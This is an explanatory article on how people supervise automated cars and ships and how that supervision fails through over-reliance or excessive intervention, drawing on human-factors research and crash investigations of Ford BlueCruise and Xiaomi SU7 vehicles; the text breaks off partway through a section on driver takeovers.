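# Over-reliance and excessive intervention in the human supervision of automated cars and ships

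## How people supervise automated cars and ships, and the two ways it fails

Many cars can now steer and hold their speed by themselves on some roads, and ships have sailed on autopilot for decades. Nearly all of them still depend on a person who watches the automation and takes over, or at least helps, when it reaches its limits. That person may sit behind the wheel, stand on a ship's bridge or work at a screen in another country. The job looks easy because most of the time they have nothing to do but watch.

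Human supervision of automated cars and ships fails in two opposite ways. In over-reliance, a driver or ship's officer relies on the automation for more than it can do, stops checking it, and takes control too late or not at all. In excessive intervention, they step in so readily that the interventions do more harm than they prevent. Measures that reduce one failure tend to increase the other. For example, if drivers are told to take the wheel as soon as they have any doubt, fewer will react too late, but more will take over unnecessarily.

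### Who controls what on the road

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard maintained by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 are relevant here.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes this to drivers as "You Drive, You Monitor". The driver may also take over at any time. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces the standard's table of roles, in which the supervising driver takes on the whole task "whenever required or desired", so the driver is allowed to brake on nothing more than a vague bad feeling.

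At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. If the driver doesn't respond, the car needs some way to limit the damage, and SAE International gives stopping in the lane as an example. At Level 4, the car drives itself within a limited area and stops safely on its own if something breaks. It doesn't need anyone to take over, so everyone inside is a passenger. Robotaxis such as Waymo's work this way.

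An automation level applies to the feature in use at the time, not to the whole car, and it describes what the driver and the system are each supposed to do. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is running is still the driver under the standard. Investigators can therefore tell from "Level 2" in a crash report who should have been watching the road, but not whether anyone was.

Driverless cars also have human helpers, though they work remotely and do less. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the 2021 revision of the standard separated two jobs that people often confuse. In remote assistance, a person guides a car that cannot work out what to do, perhaps by telling it where to go, while the car still controls its own motion. In remote driving, the person takes over the whole driving task.

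Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Nobody can watch 43 cars the way a Level 2 driver watches one. The agents give advice, and only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). When help starts with a request from the car, the car's software determines when a person looks. If the software misreads a scene but detects no uncertainty, it doesn't send a request.

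### Who controls what at sea

A crewed ship on autopilot is a lot like a Level 2 car. The autopilot holds a heading or follows a planned track, while an officer on the bridge keeps watch and takes the helm when necessary. A driver may have only a few seconds to notice a problem, but a ship's crew can have much longer. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which was off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship ran aground.

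For ships with more automation than that, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has its own scale. It divides maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) into four degrees, which *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) lists in a table. At degree one, seafarers on board run the ship with some automated help. At degrees two and three, people control the ship from another location, with seafarers still on board at degree two but not at degree three. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions by itself. The degree can change during a voyage, with little human involvement on the open sea and much more on the approach to a busy port.

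The degrees sort ships mostly by where the people are, so they have no obvious place for one important role, the supervisor in a remote operation centre on shore who watches a ship steer itself and is ready to step in. This role falls somewhere between degrees three and four. The supervisor does the same job as a Level 2 driver, but without a direct view of what is ahead.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, which took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) puts the lower size limit at 500 gross tonnage and gives 2032 as the expected year for a binding version to enter into force. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts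 first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that people who manage these ships, on board or remotely, should be able to supervise the system, check its decisions and override it if required.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), an international relations scholar, finds a contradiction in an advanced draft of the code. The draft defines an autonomous ship by its ability to operate without human intervention, but also requires human oversight. This raises the question of whether any function on such a ship can be completely autonomous. The contradiction is less serious if oversight only means that people can intervene when needed. But then someone has to judge when to intervene, and people are poorly placed to do so.

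### The job that automation leaves behind

The classic account of why this supervision fails is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are hard, and nobody chose them because people are good at them.

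An experienced operator can adjust a process with a few small, well-timed actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new state. That skill fades without use. After months of watching a machine, the operator may overshoot when they take over, correct, and overshoot the other way. They also can't easily tell whether the process is responding oddly because of a fault or because of their own clumsy correction. Takeovers tend to come when something has already gone wrong, so they require more skill than usual from someone who is out of practice.

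They also need to know what is going on. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over immediately must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by correcting for the drift until it is too large to correct. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions an "impossible task", because the owner installed the computer to make those decisions faster and better than a person can.

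The half-hour figure may not hold for driving, since a motorway offers more to look at than a panel on which nothing moves. A ship on a long passage is closer to Bainbridge's plant, with hours of quiet, slow processes, and often some time to think once trouble appears. Cars are harder in one respect, because their failures can unfold within a few seconds. Bainbridge held that human takeover can't deal with failures that fast, so the response must be automatic, and that if engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Level 2 cars instead assume that the driver can take over in time.

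Bainbridge also describes the opposite problem, in which operators intervene too much. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. In an experiment Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

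### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these two problems misuse and disuse, terms researchers still use. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often because of repeated false alarms. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with it, leaving the human job as a by-product. Bainbridge made the same complaint, and Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

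Disuse is broader than excessive intervention. A driver who never switches the system on is disusing it, and so were the night-shift operators. Excessive intervention is intermittent disuse, in which the person leaves the automation on but keeps taking over from it.

Lee and See use trust to explain why people rely too much on automation or intervene too often. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust and reliance don't always go together. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on isn't worth the effort.

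Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and it leads to misuse. Their examples include the *Royal Majesty* and an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew them into a crash. Distrust is trust that falls short of capability, and it leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

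Lee and See add two requirements for calibrated trust. Trust needs resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability should produce a large difference in trust. It also needs specificity, meaning that it should attach to particular functions of the automation and follow changes in its capability from moment to moment. A driver might have the same middling confidence in a car on a clear motorway and in roadworks with confusing lane markings. Averaged over the trip, that confidence might be exactly right, yet the driver is too wary on the motorway and too relaxed in the roadworks. Calibrated trust therefore has to match what the automation can do in the situation at hand. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), who studied software that assesses skin lesions, point out in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that much research still asks people for a single overall trust rating, which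 would not reveal this driver's problem.

People who trust automation can still supervise it carefully. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what they see, and propose investigating this further. Only experiments can settle whether designers or trainers can produce calibrated trust on purpose.

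### Four outcomes, and a problem outside them

Crash investigators and fleet managers mostly have to judge events rather than a person's trust in the automation, which is a state of mind. For each event, they can ask whether the automation needed a person to step in and whether the person did so in time.

| | The person stepped in, in time | The person did not step in, or did so too late |
|---|---|---|
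| **The automation would have failed alone** | Needed intervention | Missed intervention |
| **The automation would have coped alone** | Unneeded intervention | Automation rightly left alone |

Missed and unneeded interventions are very hard to count on the same basis. A missed intervention often ends in a wreck that investigators can examine. Little happens after an unneeded one, and once the person has taken control, nobody can see what the automation would have done. Someone has to reconstruct or simulate that to judge that the intervention was unneeded.

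Faulty intervention, in which a person takes control and makes an error that causes harm, doesn't fit in the table. For example, a driver who thinks the car is drifting might wrench the wheel and hit a vehicle in the next lane. The driver has made the same error whether or not the car was drifting. The out-of-practice operator Bainbridge described is prone to this. Remote helpers could be too, since they might send bad advice. In 2026 Senator Markey's office reported that every robotaxi company it had asked said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car cast doubt on this claim.

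### When stepping in is worth it

The supervisor has to decide before anyone can tell which row of the table applies, so the best they can do is weigh the chances.

Let p be the chance that the automation fails if the person leaves it alone. Leaving it alone costs nothing if it copes and costs a miss if it fails, so the expected cost is p × (cost of a miss). Stepping in wastes something if the automation would have coped. If it would have failed, count a successful rescue as costing nothing. The expected cost of stepping in is then (1 − p) × (cost of an unneeded intervention). The person should intervene when

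p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of an unneeded intervention)

which is the same as saying that p must be greater than

(cost of an unneeded intervention) ÷ (cost of an unneeded intervention + cost of a miss).

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) applied this kind of expected-value reasoning to the related question of whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

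If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded intervention, the threshold is p = 1/1,001. On average, one in 1,001 moments with exactly that much doubt involves a real failure. A supervisor who steps in every time will make 1,000 unneeded interventions for each needed one, and will do as well overall as a supervisor who never steps in. At any higher level of doubt, stepping in is better.

An intervention can turn out to be unneeded without being excessive. It is excessive if the person, or the system that asked them to step in, acted on too little risk, given how bad an unneeded intervention and a missed one would each be. A driver who makes hundreds of unneeded takeovers for each needed one may be nervous or perfectly sensible, and nobody can tell which without estimating how bad each mistake would be. Similarly, someone who leaves the automation alone at a risk of one in a million, and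 is unlucky, has missed an intervention without having been over-reliant.

The rule simplifies a good deal. It treats the choice as now or never, but a driver can often hover over the brake and wait for a better look, though this uses up some of the time left. It also leaves out the chance that an intervention goes wrong, which can matter a lot even when it is small. If one takeover in 1,000 goes wrong and does as much harm as a miss, then with the same costs as before, every intervention carries one more unit of expected cost, and the threshold for intervening doubles to 2/1,001, or about 1 in 500.

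The value of p depends partly on what the supervisor notices and partly on how often the automation fails, which people tend to forget. Suppose the automation fails in one out of 10,000 encounters. The supervisor catches 95% of failures and steps in wrongly in only 1% of the other encounters, so they are right 99% of the time. Over 10,000 encounters, they make an average of 0.95 needed interventions and about 100 unneeded ones, or a little over 100 unneeded interventions for each needed one.

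Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that only a small share of alarms will be true, even from a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate. Drivers dislike false warnings, and Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to designers who set alarms without considering how rare the danger was. An unneeded request to take over may therefore make the driver slower to believe the next one.

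Whether 100 unneeded interventions for each needed one is excessive depends on the harm a missed failure does, even if the supervisor behaves identically. If an unneeded intervention does 1 unit of harm and a missed failure does 1,000, leaving the automation alone for 10,000 encounters does 1,000 units of harm on average. The supervisor reduces this to 100 from unneeded interventions plus 50 from the occasional missed failure, and so is well worth having. If a missed failure does only 50 units of harm, leaving the automation alone does 50 in total, while having the supervisor does more than 100.

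If the automation improves until it fails once in 100,000 encounters, and a missed failure again does 1,000 units of harm, the same supervisor makes about 1,000 unneeded interventions for each failure. At 1 unit of harm per unneeded intervention, the total is 1,050 units per failure with the supervisor, against 1,000 without. The supervisor is as good at the job as before, but their interventions have become slightly excessive. If Bainbridge was right about attention, they would also catch fewer than 95% of failures, because failures would be so rare.

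## The Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024: drivers who did not react

In early 2024, two American drivers crashed eight days apart, each in a Ford Mustang Mach-E that was steering itself along a motorway at more than 70 mph when it came up behind a stationary car. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, and three people died in the crashes.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs both crashes, largely from data the Fords recorded. The NTSB investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its evidence includes data from cameras that tracked the drivers' eyes, so the account of where they were looking doesn't rely on their later statements.

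Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. It lets subscribers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on motorways that Ford has mapped and approved, but they must keep their eyes on the road.

### The two crashes

The first crash happened on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 pm on 24 February. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit road with little traffic. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), slightly over the 70 mph limit, and the Honda's driver died. At the Ford's speed, the Honda had been in the line of sight for about 12 seconds before the crash.

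A woman driving a Chevrolet without cruise control had reached the Honda shortly before the Ford did. She changed lanes faster than usual, but without jerking the wheel, and then saw the crash in her mirror. She estimated the gap at 5 to 15 seconds, so the Ford was too far back for her car to have hidden the Honda until the last moment.

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45 mph, and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the drivers of the Prius and the Elantra, one of whom was standing in the road while the other was climbing out of his car.

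Here too, a driver ahead of the Ford had reacted. She was watching the road but swerved her Hyundai Genesis around the two cars late, lost control and hit the barriers, though she was unhurt. The Genesis may have blocked the Ford driver's view of the Elantra. On an empty road, the Ford driver could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds, but the Ford stored only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead, so investigators couldn't work out when the Genesis moved aside.

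### Why the cars did not brake

BlueCruise's cruise control slows the car behind slower traffic. But above 65 mph it ignores stationary vehicles, meaning those that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Like a human supervisor, Ford's engineers had to trade missed interventions against unneeded ones. Above 65 mph they accepted missed interventions and relied on the driver to respond to stationary vehicles.

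Drivers had little chance of finding this out. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but doesn't mention the 65 mph cut-off. Experience could also easily mislead them, since a car that has slowed behind braking traffic hundreds of times may still drive into a vehicle that was already stopped. Drivers' trust can hardly be specific, in Lee and See's sense, when the manufacturer doesn't describe what each function can do.

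Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and both drivers had left it on. It acts only when the radar and camera together give a confidence level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia the sensors detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. The San Antonio car did not save the equivalent data.

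Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary car at night and at such speeds. Nobody had tested them under those conditions. When Ford built these cars, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, tested emergency braking against stopped cars at no more than 25 mph. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, tested it at up to about 50 mph.

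From September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking at up to 90 mph, including at night. For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the stationary car at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. Braking too late to prevent a crash may still save lives, because the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph, according to a study of US crash data that the NTSB report cites.

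### The San Antonio driver's last half minute

The automation could not handle a stopped car, so avoiding a crash depended on the driver. BlueCruise has a driver monitoring system to keep drivers watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes, and software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen. The system counts only gaze at the windscreen as looking at the road.

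When the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds straight, the car displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to a crawl or a stop.

The San Antonio driver, a 44-year-old man, had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before. At the second warning, the Honda was about 880 feet (270 metres) ahead and had been visible for about four seconds. If he had looked up and kept looking, he would have had time to change lanes.

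The camera system stored the last five seconds in detail:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds, then impact |

The driver had spent only one second in five looking at the road, but each glance at it reset the five-second timer, because a single observation of 0.2 seconds was enough. He could have carried on like this for miles without another warning. The software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for in-car displays.

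The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This total includes the four seconds at the end and the two long looks that triggered the warnings, each lasting at least five and possibly eight seconds. The period is slightly longer than 30 seconds, because a look that set off a warning 29 seconds before the crash must have begun 34 to 37 seconds before it. But he may also have looked away between the warnings, and there is no detailed record of those times.

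A glance of 0.4 seconds can be enough to spot a hazard if the viewer expects one. The report cites a laboratory experiment in which half of the road scenes contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second of video to reach 80% accuracy, and older ones a little under half a second. In another experiment only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, which is presumably still more often than drivers find a car parked in the middle of a quiet motorway. People who saw these scenes briefly missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious.

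A stationary car is also hard to recognise from a distance at night, because it looks much like a moving one. The main clue is that it appears to grow larger, and a driver who looks up for less than half a second at a time has little chance of noticing this.

Drivers who look away for longer also react more slowly once they look back. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator study of manual driving, a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road. Those who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond, and had more collisions. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average, and none of them crashed.

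### The phone that counted as the road

Throughout the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the windscreen, as an attentive driver would. But a photograph the camera took two seconds before impact shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, her forearms resting on the wheel, and her left hand holding a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone.

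In November 2024 investigators tested whether a phone could explain the record. They put a man in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan, matched his posture to the photograph and had him look at a series of marked points. The software classed his gaze as on the instruments when he looked at the top of the steering wheel with nothing in his hands, but as on the windscreen when he looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

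A result from one man in a parked car proves that the monitor can make this mistake, but doesn't show how often it does on the road. It is less certain what the driver was doing with the object. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators couldn't examine the phone for other activity. Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car had warned her for looking away, and the NTSB infers that she probably held the phone where she did to avoid more warnings. If so, the monitor changed where she looked without getting her to watch the road.

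### How much of this was over-reliance

The NTSB names over-reliance in the probable cause of both crashes, but the case for it is much stronger in San Antonio.

Investigators estimated that the driver in the Philadelphia crash had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis, which may have impaired her further. She was driving 27 mph over the limit through roadworks. In that state, she might well have hit the Elantra even if she had been steering by hand. Ford designed the driver monitor to detect distraction, not drunkenness, so it could not have identified the problem.

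Her speed also mattered. At 45 mph, she would have had a clear view of the Elantra for nearly eight seconds, and the emergency braking would have been more likely to help. Ford is partly responsible for her speed because it let drivers use BlueCruise without the function that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Even with that function on, drivers could set the car to go 20 mph over the limit.

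In San Antonio, the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. That may explain why his car was stopped in the middle of a motorway, though investigators couldn't establish the reason. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, who failed to notice the Honda, and the NTSB judged that he understood how BlueCruise worked. He knew he was supposed to watch the road, even if nobody had told him about the 65 mph cut-off.

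The main alternative explanation is ordinary distraction, since people also look at maps when they drive by hand. No recording can show what the driver would have done in a car he had to steer. He told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but twice within about half a minute he looked away for at least five seconds, long enough to travel some 550 feet at his final speed. He would have struggled to stay in his lane without automatic steering, so the automation at least made this degree of distraction possible, and he seems to have relied on it.

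Ford responded that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That is compatible with the report, in which the fault lies mostly in how Ford designed the system to work. In a longer statement, printed in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford also calls alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". This is a fair description of the Philadelphia crash, but in the San Antonio crash it applies at most to the driver of the stopped car.

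Ford had seen similar behaviour before it launched BlueCruise in 2021. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 recording that some test drivers stopped watching the road or didn't respond to warnings to take over. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that in one early trial with Super Cruise, a rival system from General Motors, 80% of participants missed critical warnings when the system disengaged. A quarter believed the car could keep steering if the lane markings disappeared.

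Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts. Clearer displays can help drivers who are confused about their role, but the San Antonio driver understood his. Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its automation is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but this doesn't show that they do.

### Where drivers look on ordinary trips

The NTSB relies on studies of people driving on public roads for evidence that partial automation makes drivers look away more, which two crashes can't establish. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021), who studied Tesla's Autopilot, found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road both lasted longer when partial automation was on.

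Reagan and colleagues ran four-week field trials, published in 2021 and 2025, in which drivers handled phones and in-car screens more when using partial automation. The 2025 study also compared two generations of one manufacturer's system and found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with the newer version, which could steer for longer without interruption. This fits Bainbridge's account of supervision, in which better automation gives the person less reason to watch.

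A weakness of these comparisons is that drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they may choose easy stretches of road where they would look away more anyway. The NTSB also mostly reports the direction of these effects, not their size. Still, the results of the trial with two generations of a system are harder to explain by road choice alone.

In 2024 Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed owners of cars with partial automation from three manufacturers. Owners said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than when driving by hand, and thought it was safer to do so. The share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across manufacturers. All of these cars needed constant supervision, so differences this large suggest that design or marketing affects how much people trust a car.

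Drivers who watch the road don't always respond to hazards. Victor and colleagues (2018) found that drivers could see a hazard coming and still expect the automation to deal with it. A camera that tracks their eyes would not detect that expectation.

Longer glances would matter less if partial automation prevented enough crashes in other ways. Cicchino (2024), at the IIHS, compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019 and found that cars with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash avoidance features such as emergency braking. These systems are older than BlueCruise, so newer ones could do better, but the study gives no reason to assume that partial automation makes up for drivers' reduced attention.

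### Stricter monitoring and its limits

In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars capable of partial automation, and asked Ford to install it in its new vehicles. It said the monitors should add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time warnings to minimize how long drivers look away.

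The letters ask Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and to limit speeding more tightly. They ask the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle. They also request better crash data to address gaps in reporting, which left Ford to learn of the San Antonio crash from an owners' forum. The requests to Ford apply only to new vehicles, not to cars already on the road.

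Euro NCAP already demands much of this from cars that want its top ratings. Its rules differ from the monitor in the two Fords in several ways:

| | Monitor in the 2022 Fords | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
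| Phone in the driver's hand | Not detected | Detected in specified positions at the wheel |

Under these rules, the San Antonio driver would have received his second warning at least two seconds earlier. His 0.4-second glances would not have reset the count of short looks. The NTSB does not establish whether he looked at the road for two full seconds after the second warning, so it is unclear whether that count would have reached 10 seconds by the time he crashed.

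Even a car that met the phone rule might not have detected the Philadelphia driver's phone. According to the report, the rule covers phones held towards the left or right of the steering wheel, below the driver's view through the windscreen. Hers was probably at the top of the wheel, in line with the road.

The IIHS published its test in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether it detects someone holding a phone-sized block. They also try to defeat the monitoring, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. Both the IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, so these crashes exposed weaknesses in a product that was not unusually poor.

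The European Union made distraction warnings compulsory for new car models from 2024 and for all new cars from July 2026. The warnings must work during manual driving as well as partial automation.

Stricter monitors will also produce more warnings, many of them for drivers who would have looked up in time without one. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received a first warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. When warnings are that common and almost never precede a crash, drivers may learn to do just enough to stop them. A longer reset time makes this harder, and two seconds of looking at the road is more useful than 0.2. But the Euro NCAP and IIHS tests measure what a monitor detects, not whether drivers of high-scoring cars crash less.

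The NTSB considers designing the automation to keep drivers involved a stronger approach. Some systems share the steering with the driver and hold the lane less precisely. Research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) suggests that drivers stay more engaged when they can feel that the steering is imperfect. This requires their hands to be on the wheel, so it does not help drivers using BlueCruise in its hands-free mode.

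## The Xiaomi SU7 crash of 2025 and how long a driver needs to take over

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui province, China, when it warned its driver of an obstacle. Unlike the drivers in the BlueCruise crashes a year earlier, she reacted, turning the wheel and braking about a second after the warning. About a second later, the car hit a concrete barrier, killing her and her two passengers, who were former classmates.

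The car was an SU7, an electric saloon made by the smartphone company Xiaomi. The driver was using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's Level 2 system for motorways, so she was supposed to watch the road throughout.

### The last 64 metres

Xiaomi published a summary of the car's data three days after the crash. 孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, a Chinese newspaper report, reproduce it second by second:

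| Time | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver switches the system on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Warning for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, with the wheel turned 22° left and the brake pedal 31% down |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1° to the right, brake pedal 38% down |
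| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Car triggers an automatic emergency call |

The car's last recorded speed before the impact was 97 km/h (60 mph), according to the Xiaomi statement quoted in *Fatal car crash in Anhui raises public concern* (Zhao, 2025). Xiaomi gave no speeds between 116 and 97 km/h.

The times are in whole seconds, so the gap between warning and impact could be anywhere from about one second to more than four. The car's distance from the obstacle narrows this down. *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), another Chinese newspaper report, puts it at about 64 metres when the warning came. A car covers 64 metres in 2.0 seconds at 116 km/h and in 2.4 seconds at 97 km/h, so the driver had a little over two seconds. Xiaomi says she reacted within one second, which left her roughly 30 metres.

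Roadworks had closed her side of the expressway, so traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway. The warning alerted her to an obstacle but did not indicate the new route.

All of this relies on what Xiaomi chose to publish. The company gave its data to the police, but road accident reports in China usually aren't public, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, which covers a different SU7 crash. The nearest thing to an official finding is a recall of 116,887 standard SU7s for a software update, which China's market regulator announced in September 2025. The reason, according to a translation of the notice in TAIBO's *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025), is that in "extreme special scenarios" the motorway system may not recognise a hazard, warn of it or handle it well enough, which makes a collision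 more likely if the driver doesn't intervene in time.

The notice doesn't mention the Anhui crash, but Ren connects the two in *Xiaomi recalls nearly 117,000 SU7 vehicles after fatal crash raises safety concerns*. A late warning at a roadworks diversion fits the notice's description of the defect well. It is odd to rely on the driver to compensate for this defect, because a late warning takes away the time the driver needs to do so.

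### Why the car did not stop itself

A car braking as hard as it can on a dry road slows by about 9 metres per second every second. From 116 km/h it stops in about 58 metres, plus a few more while the brakes build up pressure. If the SU7 had braked fully when it issued the warning, it would have stopped at about the barrier, or hit it slowly. Between the warning and the impact, it slowed on average at about a quarter of the full-braking rate, partly because the driver braked.

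The car had automatic emergency braking. According to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025), the system could brake for a stationary vehicle at night at up to 120 km/h, but not for cones, barriers or guardrails. TechNode links this limit to the risk of false braking, and Ford made the same trade-off with BlueCruise's cruise control.

The standard SU7 also lacked lidar, a laser sensor that measures the shape and distance of objects better than a camera does in poor light. Lidar might have detected the barrier earlier, but nobody has shown that it would have.

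### What a takeover involves

A takeover begins when the driver notices that something is wrong, often because of a chime or a vibration. They look up, put their hands on the wheel and move a foot to the pedals. They work out what is ahead and what the traffic alongside is doing, then decide whether to brake, steer or do both. After they act, they have to steady the car, because a sharp turn at motorway speed needs a well-judged turn back.

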